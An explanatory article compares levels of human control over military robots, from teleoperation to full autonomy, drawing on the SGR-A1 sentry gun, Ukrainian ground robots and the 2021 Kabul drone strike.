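# Levels of autonomy for battlefield robots: remote control, human supervision and full autonomy compared

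## Who decides what: from remote control to full autonomy

Military robots are uncrewed machines that armed forces use on land, at sea and in the air to scout, carry supplies, dispose of bombs and attack. Nearly all of them combine human control with automation. They range from machines that a distant operator steers throughout the mission to weapons that search an area, pick a target and strike it with nobody watching. Automation lets a machine react faster than a person can and keep working under jamming (radio interference meant to cut or corrupt the link between operator and machine). Human control keeps someone who understands the situation and has legal duties involved in the use of force.

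Much of the public argument is about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. No definition is universally accepted, although the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and a UN special rapporteur have all used similar ones. A weapon can select targets without anything like intelligence. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2017) gives the example of Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects warships against incoming missiles. Its software classifies an object as a target if the object is coming closer, its predicted path ends at the ship, and its speed lies between limits that the crew can adjust.

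### Steering, supervising and authorising

In teleoperation, a person continuously controls a machine from a distance over radio, satellite or cable. The operator of a teleoperated ground robot (an uncrewed ground vehicle, or UGV) watches a camera feed and works the throttle, the steering and, if there is one, the gun. If the link fails, the operator can no longer control the vehicle.

Under supervisory control, a person sets a goal, such as a point on a map, and an onboard computer pursues it using the machine's sensors and motors. The person monitors progress and corrects or reprograms the machine when necessary. Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer who studied remotely controlled machines, distinguished supervisory control from remote control. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) discusses his diagram of the distinction. An inner circuit runs from sensor to computer to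 motor and back without a human. An outer circuit adds a person, who is literally "in the loop", receiving information from the computer and sending it instructions.

In debates about weapons, "the loop" refers more narrowly to the decision to use force. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks a target only after a person authorises the attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody authorising, watching or able to intervene. These terms don't specify who drives, navigates or searches. A teleoperated robot with a gun has a human in the loop, and so does a robot that drives itself to a junction, scans the road, marks a figure on a screen and waits for permission to shoot, although its operator does far less.

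Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, argue that calling a machine "autonomous" means nothing until the speaker names the task. A landmine and a toaster, in their example, both work by a simple mechanical switch and run unsupervised once activated, but people have handed them very different tasks. An attack also involves many tasks: finding and tracking possible targets, identifying them, ranking them, aiming, choosing when to fire, homing in and detonating. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, divide a weapon into four functions (mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger) and observe that designers can automate each to a different degree. A precision-guided munition moves, triggers and sometimes navigates by itself, but a person chooses its target.

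The split means that a tank's crew may drive it, choose where it goes and fire its main gun while another of its weapons, an active protection system, operates with complete autonomy. This system detects an incoming anti-tank missile and fires at it before it hits. SIPRI identified 17 designs, all of which run the whole sequence from detection to firing without waiting for the crew, because there is no time to wait. A system that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical missile only if the enemy launched it from at least 400 metres away. The crew can switch the system off, so they are formally on the loop, but each shot is over in a fraction of a second, too fast for them to veto.

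### Numbered scales, and the case against them

The best-known scale for dividing work between person and computer comes from a 1978 report by Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The version engineers usually cite has ten steps. At step 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at step 2, a short list at step 3 and a single recommendation at step 4. At step 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At step 7 it acts and then always reports to the person, at step 8 it reports only if asked, and at step 9 it reports only if its program calls for it. At step 10 it acts and ignores the person. For the decision to fire, step 5 corresponds to a human in the loop, and step 6 is one form of a human on the loop.

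In 2014, the human–robot interaction researchers Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers published a framework that suits robots better, since a robot has to move through the world as well as process information. They divided a task into sensing, planning and acting, and asked whether the human, the robot or both do each part. The answers determine the level of autonomy, on a scale of named levels from manual operation to full autonomy. In their approach, a designer first considers the task and its surroundings, including how much damage an error would do, and then picks a level.

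By that time a task force advising the US Secretary of Defense had already reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels altogether. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), objects mainly that the scales focus on the computer rather than on how computer and operator work together, which is what matters for a mission. The scales also suggest that a vehicle stays at one level throughout a mission. In practice a mission consists of many functions, several of them running at once, and the division of labour can differ for each and change from minute to minute, so a robot can be at several levels at the same time.

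The task force also objected, on more practical grounds, to how military programmes had used Sheridan's vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment. The programmes had treated its levels as development milestones and spent money on reaching the next one. According to the Defense Science Board, this produced brittle designs that worked in the expected situation and needed extra staff in any other.

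As a replacement the task force proposed that designers examine every system from three sides:

- who does what at each echelon, from the operator of a single vehicle, through the section leader who plans for several, to the mission commander;
- how that division shifts between phases of a mission, for instance when new targets appear or the weather worsens;
- what the whole system gives up in exchange for each gain. Software tuned for the best result in familiar conditions, for example, tends to fail badly in unfamiliar ones.

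These questions are sensible for someone buying or building a robot, and the task force presented the framework as a starting point for that purpose. They are less useful for finding out whether a person approved a particular attack. The task force also insisted that people supervise all autonomous systems at some level and that fully autonomous systems do not exist. That is true if "supervision" includes the commander who sends the weapon out, but by that definition a minefield is supervised too. Scharre and Horowitz accepted the objection to levels but kept the loop terms to describe one dimension of autonomy, the relationship between person and machine in a specified task. They treat the choice of task and the machine's complexity as two further dimensions. Complexity does not determine the degree of human control, since a crude device can run with none and a sophisticated one can require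 permission at every step.

### One ground robot in four settings

Suppose a platoon sends a tracked ground robot to watch a road junction. The robot carries cameras, a machine gun and a radio, and its software can drive, recognise shapes and aim. Only the software mode and the operator's orders differ between the four settings below.

| Setting | Who drives | Who finds the target | Who authorises fire | Who can stop it |
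|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The operator, continuously | The operator, on the camera picture | The operator, by pulling the trigger | The operator, by releasing the trigger |
| Human in the loop | Software, to a point that the operator set | Software marks a candidate and the operator checks it | The operator, for each target | The operator, by withholding approval |
| Human on the loop | Software | Software | Nobody for the individual target; a commander activated the mode | The operator, if there is time and the link works |
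| Human out of the loop | Software | Software | Nobody for the individual target; a commander sent the robot out | Nobody |

Other combinations are possible. The operator might steer by hand while the gun fires automatically under supervision, or the robot might drive itself while the operator does all the searching and shooting. The table pairs more automated driving with more automated firing because that is easy to follow, not because the engineering requires it.

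Jamming the link to the operator affects each level of autonomy differently. A teleoperated robot halts or follows a simple instruction, such as reversing along its track. With a human in the loop, the robot can keep driving and watching but cannot fire, because it cannot receive approval. With a human on the loop, the weapon needs no approval, so jamming removes only the operator's ability to stop it. The human is then out of the loop, unless the weapon is designed to stop firing when it loses contact. SIPRI reports that published details of Trophy, an Israeli active protection system, suggest that on an uncrewed vehicle it shuts down if communication with the remote operator fails.

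The law of war bears most directly on the column on authorising fire, through three principles. Distinction requires parties to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. An operator who approves each shot can apply these rules to the person or vehicle on the screen. When nobody approves individual shots, the commander has to apply them beforehand to everything the weapon might fire at in that place and during that time. This is easier for a gun that fires only at fast objects heading for a ship than for a robot at a road junction.

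Human control does not guarantee sound judgement. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly detected an aircraft that was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency. But the officers, who were under stress and expected an attack, mistook it for a combat aircraft descending towards them.

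The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which becomes more likely as volume rises. Avengers, a Ukrainian software platform that searches drone and camera footage for Russian equipment, can identify up to 12,000 objects a week, or about one every 50 seconds, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets and allocate the munitions, so the system has humans in the loop. The piece raises the question of how long they can keep up with this rate before they are approving targets without properly checking them. The answer depends largely on how many analysts share the work. In a passage quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, American diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons said that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve whatever the weapon recommends exercises little judgement,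 if any. Proposals for "meaningful human control" over weapons respond to this concern.

Wilson and colleagues go further and want writers to use the loop metaphor much less. They object that "human in the loop" reassures the public while leaving out what the person can see, when that person can step in, and whether stepping in has any effect. Their subject is automated decision-making in general, and much of their case rests on an analysis of language, but they also cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people working with AI systems did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The phrase is still useful for weapons because it indicates whether an attack requires someone's approval, although it does not indicate how good that approval is.

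### The SGR-A1 sentry gun

Outsiders may not even be able to tell whether a robot needs human approval to fire. The standard example is the SGR-A1, a stationary sentry gun that the South Korean manufacturer Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the buffer strip between South and North Korea. The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border* reported that when the government unveiled an armed guard robot for the border, the Commerce Ministry said it could sound an alarm, fire a machine gun or rubber bullets, and distinguish people from vehicles. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), the SGR-A1's cameras and heat and motion detectors can spot a person two miles away by day and one mile away by night. It can also issue a spoken warning, recognise raised hands as surrender, and hit targets at up to 800 metres.

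Accounts conflict on whether the Samsung gun can fire without a person. Velez-Green cites a report from California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news organisations, all of whom say the gun has an autonomous mode. He also quotes Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, as saying in 2007 that the final decision about shooting "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers that the robot must be able to make that decision itself. The inference is weak, because Yoo could have been describing a requirement for human approval that his team had built into the gun.

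Samsung Techwin repeatedly denied the claim. In 2007 the company said that a person has to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said the robots could watch but not fire automatically. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons and had no motive to protect the company, also wrote that the gun fires if a human gives the command. Firlej and Taeihagh classify its targeting, but not its trigger, as autonomous. Velez-Green himself concluded that no outsider could be sure, and noted that neither Samsung nor the South Korean government could easily admit to an autonomous mode after the gun's bad press.

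The engineering helps to explain why the dispute has lasted. A sentry gun that finds, tracks and aims at a person by itself already has almost everything it needs to shoot by itself. The only remaining difference may be a software condition that determines whether it waits for the operator's signal. SIPRI describes air defence fire-control systems with two modes, one in which an operator must approve every launch and another in which the system fires within set parameters while the operator can abort. Crews use the same radar and launcher in both. It is unproven whether the SGR-A1 has a comparable switch. Even if its maker's denials are accurate, a customer might be able to alter the robot, since experts quoted in TribLive's *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* suggested that an operator could hack it so that it fires on its own. A physical key that breaks the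 firing circuit would be harder to bypass than a line of code, but a photograph would not show either safeguard.

An operator in the loop can look at the picture and refuse to fire, whereas an operator on the loop, as Velez-Green concedes, could shut the gun down after it had fired on the wrong person. That would protect later victims but probably not the first. He thought the risk acceptable in the DMZ because civilians cannot get in, and he reports that Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat any human there as an enemy. Compliance with the principle of distinction then depends on the fence keeping civilians out, and the same program would violate that principle at an ordinary border.

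Sources also disagree about where the SGR-A1 has been deployed. Velez-Green cites reports that it was first tested in the DMZ in 2010 and that several units were operating by 2015. In 2017, SIPRI listed the gun as retired and wrote that South Korea had never fielded it in the DMZ, where the 1953 armistice prohibits such weapons, though the army had tested it in Afghanistan and Iraq. An inspector would need to examine a gun's software, its wiring and its crew's orders to establish how much autonomy it had on a given day.

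## Remotely driven ground robots in Ukraine

Most ground robots in the war between Russia and Ukraine are wheeled or tracked carts driven remotely by operators in shelters or command posts. Washington Monthly (2026) reports that several armies built prototypes nearly a century ago, but credits Ukraine with the first effective large-scale use.

Small drones created the need for ground robots in Ukraine. Both armies watch the front so closely from the air that people and vehicles spotted there rarely survive more than a few minutes, and soldiers call this strip the kill zone. Food, ammunition and casualties still have to cross it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025) attributes Russian gains around that city to months of preparation, including strikes that degraded Ukrainian supply routes. Bidochko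 (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, explains that loads normally pass from trucks to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Robots have taken over much of this last stretch.

### What the missions consist of

Ukrainian forces carried out more than 100,000 missions with ground robots between the start of 2026 and 20 August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). Its monthly figures total 101,992, or about one mission every 3.3 minutes. The pace has risen since, and monthly missions went from 7,511 in January to 31,398 in October, according to later ministry figures in Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026).

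These totals cover logistics and evacuation missions but exclude combat missions. Units record their missions in DELTA, a military command system, and specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, verify them. Units earn points for verified missions that they can spend on equipment, so they have a reason to report as many missions as they can. The totals don't show how many robots units lost on these missions.

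Supply work dominates even in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the units best known for its armed robots. Bidochko reports that about 95 per cent of the brigade's robot tasks involve logistics or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. Its robots delivered 30 tonnes in January 2025 and 300 tonnes in January 2026. A typical load is 200 to 300 kilograms, according to the ministry's *Machines instead of people* (2026). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, uses a figure of 20 kilograms per soldier in its own calculation. At that figure, one robot carries as much as 10 to 15 people on foot. The trips are slow. One unit's Termit robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, nearly five hours per trip.

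Mud and cold reduce what the robots can do. The commander of the brigade's armed-robot company, callsign Makar, said ground robots handled about 80 per cent of front-line logistics in July and August, according to dev.ua's *NRCs provide almost all frontline logistics*. Their share fell to 50 per cent when the weather worsened, partly because the ground was harder to cross.

### A night mission with three robots

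In summer 2026 a reporter for Washington Monthly watched Makar's company, NC-13, try to blow up a Russian bunker. The crew had a commander, a navigator and three operators, one for each robot. Each robot was about 90 centimetres long and 60 centimetres tall and carried enough explosive to destroy a small building.

The crew first plotted a route on satellite images taken in daylight. They had to allow for mines, craters, mud, abandoned vehicles and the fibre-optic cable that litters the kill zone because both sides control drones through it. Another danger was enemy FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies using the view from an onboard camera. These drones often carry explosives on a one-way flight, and some lie on the ground until a target passes.

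The link ran through Starlink, a satellite internet service. Each robot carried a terminal, so the operators could sit about 50 kilometres from the target. A technician said the operators could have driven the robots from New York. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, reports that Starlink keeps operators connected for far longer than ordinary radio, which is easy to jam, although Starlink can be jammed too.

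By midnight the robots were moving. Each operator had a grainy black-and-white picture from the robot's camera and, on a screen above it, daytime aerial footage of the terrain from a day or two before. They steered with small joysticks while the commander called out the turns. The robots travelled at a fast walking pace, about 30 metres apart. After sunrise the camera pictures turned to colour, and a drone supplied a live view from above. The crew could now see the whole column and guide it around waiting drones and what they took to be mines.

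At about 5 a.m., a few kilometres short of the bunker, the lead operator saw something that worried him at a tree line and reversed his robot, which brought it closer to the others. A Russian drone then destroyed two of the three robots, and the explosion destroyed the third. The crew held a short review and went home.

### Driving with a delay and a narrow view

Unlike a driver in the vehicle, a remote driver sees the road after a delay, because the video takes time to arrive. The driver's commands also take time to travel back to the robot. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, covering a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the total delay. At 10 km/h (2.8 metres per second), a half-second delay means that the robot travels 1.4 metres before a command takes effect.

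| Speed | Delay of 0.25 s | Delay of 0.5 s | Delay of 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | 0.4 m | 0.8 m | 1.7 m |
| 8 km/h | 0.6 m | 1.1 m | 2.2 m |
| 10 km/h | 0.7 m | 1.4 m | 2.8 m |
| 20 km/h | 1.4 m | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |

The delays in the table are examples, and real ones vary with the link and the video equipment. The lowest speed is roughly that of NC-13's robots, and 8 km/h is the speed of the Tarhan supply robot in Frontliner's *Robotic warfare*. During a half-second delay at 6 km/h, an NC-13 robot travels nearly its own length. That distance hardly matters on an open road, but it does beside a mine or a ditch, and the operator's reaction time adds to it. Crews would like to go faster. In an interview for Liuksikov's *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology* (2025), Makar gave 15 to 20 km/h as an example of what his company might ask a manufacturer for.

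Delay also makes the robot harder to steer. The operator turns the joystick, sees no response and turns it further. Both commands then take effect, the robot swings too far, and the correction overshoots in the other direction. A changing delay is worse than a constant one because the operator can't learn to allow for it. Driving slowly or stopping often to let the video catch up helps, but both keep the robot in the kill zone for longer.

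Jessie Chen, Ellen Haas and Michael Barnes of the US Army Research Laboratory reviewed more than 150 papers on driving and operating robots remotely in *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots* (2007). They attributed poor performance to time lags, low-bandwidth video, low frame rates, two-dimensional views and the loss of the operator's bodily sense of movement. Together these weaken the operator's situational awareness, or grasp of what is around the robot and what is about to happen.

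The cameras on NC-13's robots were so low that a patch of poppies filled the screen. From that height, a tuft of grass can hide a crater, and a flat image gives few clues to the crater's depth. A driver on board would feel a wheel slip or the vehicle start to tip, but a remote operator has to infer this from the picture. A forward-facing camera also can't show a drone approaching from above or behind. The aerial drone and the navigator partly made up for these limits, but the operation then needed an extra aircraft and an extra person.

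Software can take over some of the driving. In late November 2026, soldiers from the Lava regiment of Khartiia, a corps of Ukraine's National Guard, said that one of their robots had driven nearly 20 kilometres without an operator intervening, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*. They had scanned the route beforehand with a laser sensor to build a three-dimensional model of it, and the robot used cameras and other sensors to navigate and detect obstacles. The soldiers said that automated driving lets operators concentrate on mines and ambushes, and helps when the link fails. The claim is the regiment's own, and a route scanned in advance is much easier to drive than unknown ground. Noone reports that even the latest machine-vision systems struggle to cross the churned-up soil between the lines.

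### Who decides to fire

Ukrainian commanders say that a person still decides whether to fire. The deputy commander of a tank battalion in the 33rd Mechanised Brigade said that modern ground robots can move, observe and detect the enemy by themselves, but that the operator decides whether to open fire, according to a BBC report relayed by the Croatian news site tportal. He cited ethics and the law of war, because a robot might misidentify a target or attack a civilian. NC-13's deputy commander told Washington Monthly that "only a man can pull the trigger".

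As with the SGR-A1, an outsider can't easily tell whether the operator aims such a robot's gun by hand or only approves targets that software has found. In July 2026 a Ukrainian uncrewed boat put a ground robot ashore on the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip on the Black Sea. The robot carried a remotely operated machine gun with an AI-assisted targeting system, according to Bidochko. "Assisted" could mean that the software only highlights a person on the screen, or that it also keeps the gun aimed at that person. Commanders' statements are good evidence of the orders they give their crews, but weaker evidence of what the software could do under different orders.

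Delay affects shooting as well as driving. With a half-second delay, a person running at 4 metres per second is 2 metres from where the screen shows them, so the gunner will miss unless the gunner or the software allows for the lag. Makar told Liuksikov that it is hard to train a machine gunner, and harder to train one to work remotely through a turret whose software has its own quirks. A poor picture also makes it harder to apply the principle of distinction, because the operator has to judge from a few pixels whether a figure is holding a rifle, a stretcher or a white cloth.

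### What the robots cost and how often they fail

One Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. His comrades lost six robots trying to fetch him before a seventh travelled 64 kilometres and brought him back alive. Bidochko, who recounts the case, argues that the losses look disastrous if one counts only equipment but were justified compared with repeatedly sending rescue teams over the same ground. The Ukrainian news outlet NV puts the price of a fully equipped robot at up to about $20,000, so the six would have cost roughly $120,000 at most.

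Operators reason in the same way about routine supply runs. One operator told Frontliner that losing two soldiers, an armoured vehicle and their equipment would cost the state about fifty times as much as losing a robot. By his figures, losing dozens of robots to save one crew would still cost the state less than losing the crew and its vehicle, even before counting the lives themselves.

Robots offer less of an advantage when a wounded soldier is waiting and no rescue team would have gone anyway, because a failed robot delays the evacuation. Evacuation in Ukraine now takes between 24 and 72 hours, according to The Cipher Brief, which mentions a soldier who lost a leg to a shrapnel wound that should have been easy to treat. At least one Ukrainian battalion reported that its evacuation robots failed to reach the position in four out of five cases, according to The Week's *Ukraine unleashes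 killer robots on the battlefield*, which cites the technology site Ars Technica.

NC-13, by contrast, says that 75 per cent of the robots it sends into the kill zone reach their targets and complete their missions. Part of the gap may come from the type of mission. A robot carrying explosives makes a one-way trip at a time its crew chooses, while an evacuation robot has to go when someone is hurt and then return. If a robot had a 75 per cent chance of surviving each leg, it would complete the round trip only 56 per cent of the time. But the return leg doesn't account for the battalion's result, because its robots mostly failed on the way out. Terrain, equipment and crew skill probably differed too, and both units reported their own figures.

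Some units have done much better. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reports that the robots of the Third Army Corps, which includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, have evacuated 600 wounded soldiers. The brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. However, UA.NEWS reports that soldiers from the Lava regiment put robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3 per cent. The brigade is therefore far from typical, although that share may be based on a total that includes many journeys well behind the front, where ambulances can drive.

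Even a successful rescue can be slow. In March 2026, near Pokrovsk, commanders judged a route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle and sent a Bizon ground robot. The round trip of about 24 kilometres took 12 hours, an average of 2 km/h. An FPV drone hit the robot, and the operator briefly lost contact, but the casualty survived. Damaged robots often return to service. NV reports that if the enemy hasn't destroyed a robot at the front line, crews can recover it and repair it for another five to seven missions. Some robots have completed 15 missions, while others are lost on their first.

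Attacks on defended positions can use up robots even faster. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated the 28-robot assault. Russia also loses ground robots. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, but Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213. A robot that is hit isn't always destroyed, which might explain some of the difference. Neither number is reliable enough to support a loss rate.

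### Who is still at the front

In the best-known case of robots replacing soldiers, a single armed robot reportedly held a position for 45 days. According to Washington Monthly, the unit NC-13 used a cart with a Browning machine gun, which operators controlled by radio from a shelter about 4 kilometres behind the line. No soldier went near the line, and no Ukrainian was killed or injured. This account comes from the unit and its corps. Washington Monthly and The Cipher Brief date the episode to the end of 2025, while razomua.media's *A robot doesn't bleed* dates it to the beginning of that year.

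The robot needed reloading and servicing every 48 hours, or about 22 times in 45 days. Either it drove back to its crew each time, leaving the position empty, or the crew went forward to it and were exposed. The first is more likely if it is true that no soldier approached the line, and it would mean the robot guarded the position in shifts rather than continuously.

The operators were still on the battlefield. Washington Monthly describes the kill zone as 20 miles wide, and tportal says it extends 20 to 25 kilometres from the line of contact, so a shelter 4 kilometres back is inside it by either measure. They were safer than a machine-gun crew in a trench, because they were underground and the enemy had to find them first. But a radio link needs an antenna within range of the robot, and the enemy can look for the antenna.

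Russia deliberately targets drone crews. The Cipher Brief reports that Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, has attacked Ukrainian forces well behind the front since 2024. One brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week. Another lost most of its antennas and other communications gear, vehicles and drone launch sites. The article is an opinion piece that doesn't name the brigades or distinguish aircraft pilots from ground-robot drivers. But ground-robot crews who work from similar shelters with similar antennas face the same threat. An army that shifts its fighting power from infantry to operators also gives the enemy a strong reason to attack the operators.

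Satellite links let operators work much farther from the front. As defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov set a goal of letting drone operators work from anywhere in the country. That would protect the operators, but other people would still have to bring the robots forward. NC-13's command centre was about 50 kilometres from the bunker, and at a fast walking pace the robots could have covered only about 30 kilometres in five hours, so someone must have delivered them well over ten kilometres closer to the front.

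Frontliner followed such a delivery with a crew from Khartiia. Soldiers covered the Tarhan robot with a tarpaulin and drove it out on a trailer. They loaded it with ammunition, water and cigarettes, then put on helmets and body armour for the last part of the drive. At the launch site they unloaded quickly, because a Russian drone could have struck at any moment. The operator, dozens of kilometres away, took over only once the robot was ready to leave. In a workshop farther back, mechanics worked around the clock without days off, because robots arrive from the factory unready for combat. The mechanics solder on extra communication modules, set up the links and test each vehicle.

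According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's Khartiia corps said about ten Russian soldiers died in an assault it carried out with only aerial drones and ground robots. The corps reminded viewers of the footage that the assault had involved dozens of planners, scouts, operators, engineers, mechanics and signallers.

The infantry who meet the robot at forward positions are usually in the greatest danger. They have to come out to unload supplies and may have to lift a wounded comrade onto the robot. The German broadcaster DW reports that the need to keep their shelters hidden is one reason Ukrainian units increasingly send ground robots rather than cars.

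### Taking prisoners and holding ground

In summer 2025 NC-13 attacked a Russian dugout in the Kharkiv region with FPV drones and explosive-laden ground robots. According to The Week, The New York Times described footage, apparently of the same attack, that shows robots carrying about 30 kilograms of explosive each. One drove into the stronghold and blew up while the others stayed back to observe. The Russians inside then asked to surrender by holding up a cardboard sign. Drone operators watched them leave the dugout and walk along a dirt road, and a Ukrainian soldier approached only once they were lying on the ground.

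In this attack, human control mattered for recognizing surrender as well as for aiming. The law of war forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered, and an operator can read a handwritten sign that no programmer thought of. The robots couldn't search or guard the prisoners, so a soldier had to do it.

The robots also couldn't occupy the dugout. Makar told Liuksikov that NC-13's task had been to prepare the area for an infantry advance. Capturing the defenders was a surprise. Infantry took over the position within 15 minutes without firing a shot or losing anyone. He wants commanders to plan attacks so that robots go first and infantry follow according to the result. By December 2025 his company had attacked with up to five robots at once.

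Makar believes that robots can take over up to 80 per cent of an infantryman's tasks, but he says they don't replace people, because people have to operate, maintain and improve them. Other Ukrainian officers agree. Oleksandr Afanasiev, who commands a ground-robot battalion in the K2 brigade, said that infantry can't be replaced but should have robots in support, according to tportal. The chief of staff of the Azov brigade calls the robots "workhorses". After robots captured another Russian position in 2026, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) likewise predicted that robots would have their greatest effect in supporting roles for the foreseeable future.

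These officers have an interest in keeping their infantry, but the way the 3rd Assault Brigade divides tasks supports their view. A remotely driven cart is well suited to carrying 250 kilograms along a known route, and losing the cart matters little. Makar says these runs have established routes and fixed destinations, while each attack mission needs its own plan. Someone also has to search a position, repair it and defend it from several directions, and a robot with one camera and one gun can do only part of that.

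Ukraine's leaders want to use robots to reduce the number of soldiers at the front. The defence ministry aims to move all front-line logistics to robots, and the armed forces plan for robots to replace up to 30 per cent of personnel in the most difficult sectors by the end of 2026, according to The Insider, an independent Russian outlet. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, has estimated that robots could cut the need for front-line infantry by a similar share.

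Many of the positions that robots would fill are already vacant. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian front-line units operate at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and some at 30 per cent. In such a unit, a robot that carries ammunition frees a soldier to hold the trench, so the number of people there may not fall.

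## Remotely piloted aircraft and the Kabul strike of 2021

The US Air Force's Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, are teleoperated aircraft that carry cameras and Hellfire missiles. Their crews sit much farther from the fighting than Ukraine's ground-robot operators do, often on another continent, and can watch a target for hours before an attack without being in danger. A human in the loop authorises each attack, but this has not been enough to prevent wrongful ones. In Uruzgan province in February 2010 and in Kabul in August 2021, American forces watched Afghan civilians through these cameras for hours, mistook them for enemies and killed them.

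### How crews fly a Predator or Reaper

A drone crew consists of a pilot, a camera operator and an intelligence analyst, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). In the Uruzgan case, the pilot worked in a cramped control room in Nevada, 7,000 miles away. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* describes him steering with a joystick while watching live video and talking by radio to troops on the ground. The camera operator, also called the sensor operator, sat to his right.

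*Under Afghan Skies (1)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, draws on the investigation file to trace the link between crew and aircraft. A crew at Kandahar launched the Predator over a direct radio link, which works only while the aircraft is in line of sight. They then handed it over to the crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. From there the signal ran by fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the Atlantic to Ramstein in Germany, then by satellite to the aircraft. A crew near the runway also handles landings, when the delay on the long route would be most dangerous.

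Many other people see the same video. In the Uruzgan case, analysts called screeners watched it in Florida and typed what they saw into a chat channel, and the third member of the Nevada crew read their messages aloud. The pilot then radioed information to an air controller who was with the ground troops and spoke for their commander. A later Predator strike killed American troops in Helmand. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* lists participants in that strike at a Marine base in Afghanistan, along with the crew in Nevada, an analyst in Indiana and a mission coordinator in California.

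A remotely piloted aircraft needs a large staff. If crews work eight-hour shifts, one continuous patrol takes nine people a day just to fill the three crew seats. Covering days off takes more people, and the patrol also needs a launch crew, mechanics and screeners. In Kabul, American forces used up to six Reapers at once to watch a single compound, which required up to 18 crew members at a time.

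### Eight hours over Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American troops and at least 170 Afghan civilians at Kabul airport. General Kenneth McKenzie (2021), then head of U.S. Central Command, said that in the 36 hours before the drone strike his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, some of them conflicting. Many mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

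On the morning of 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at the compound that the Reapers were watching. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old engineer at an American aid group, Nutrition and Education International. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) uses 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's investigation to show how analysts interpreted his day. The New York Times, which published the article, had earlier interviewed his colleagues and relatives about what he was doing. The times in the table are McKenzie's.

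| Local time | What the cameras showed | How the Americans read it | What Ahmadi was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | The car stops at a compound and a man hands over a bag | A visit to an ISIS-K safe house | Collecting his boss's laptop from his boss's home |
| 9:05 a.m. to 4:39 p.m. | The car makes several stops, and men with bags get in and out | An erratic route meant to avoid surveillance | Driving colleagues to and from work |
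| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men load heavy objects into the boot | Explosives | Loading canisters of water to take home |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a walled courtyard and someone shuts the gate | A staging point for the attack, with an accomplice | Arriving home |

At 4:53 p.m. a Hellfire missile hit the car. The strike team had watched it for eight hours, but had only about two minutes to study the courtyard with the car inside. McKenzie said they fired then because the car was stationary and about 3 kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. They set the missile to explode inside the vehicle and expected the courtyard walls to shield pedestrians in the street. These precautions gave little protection to people in the courtyard, where the team had counted two adult men.

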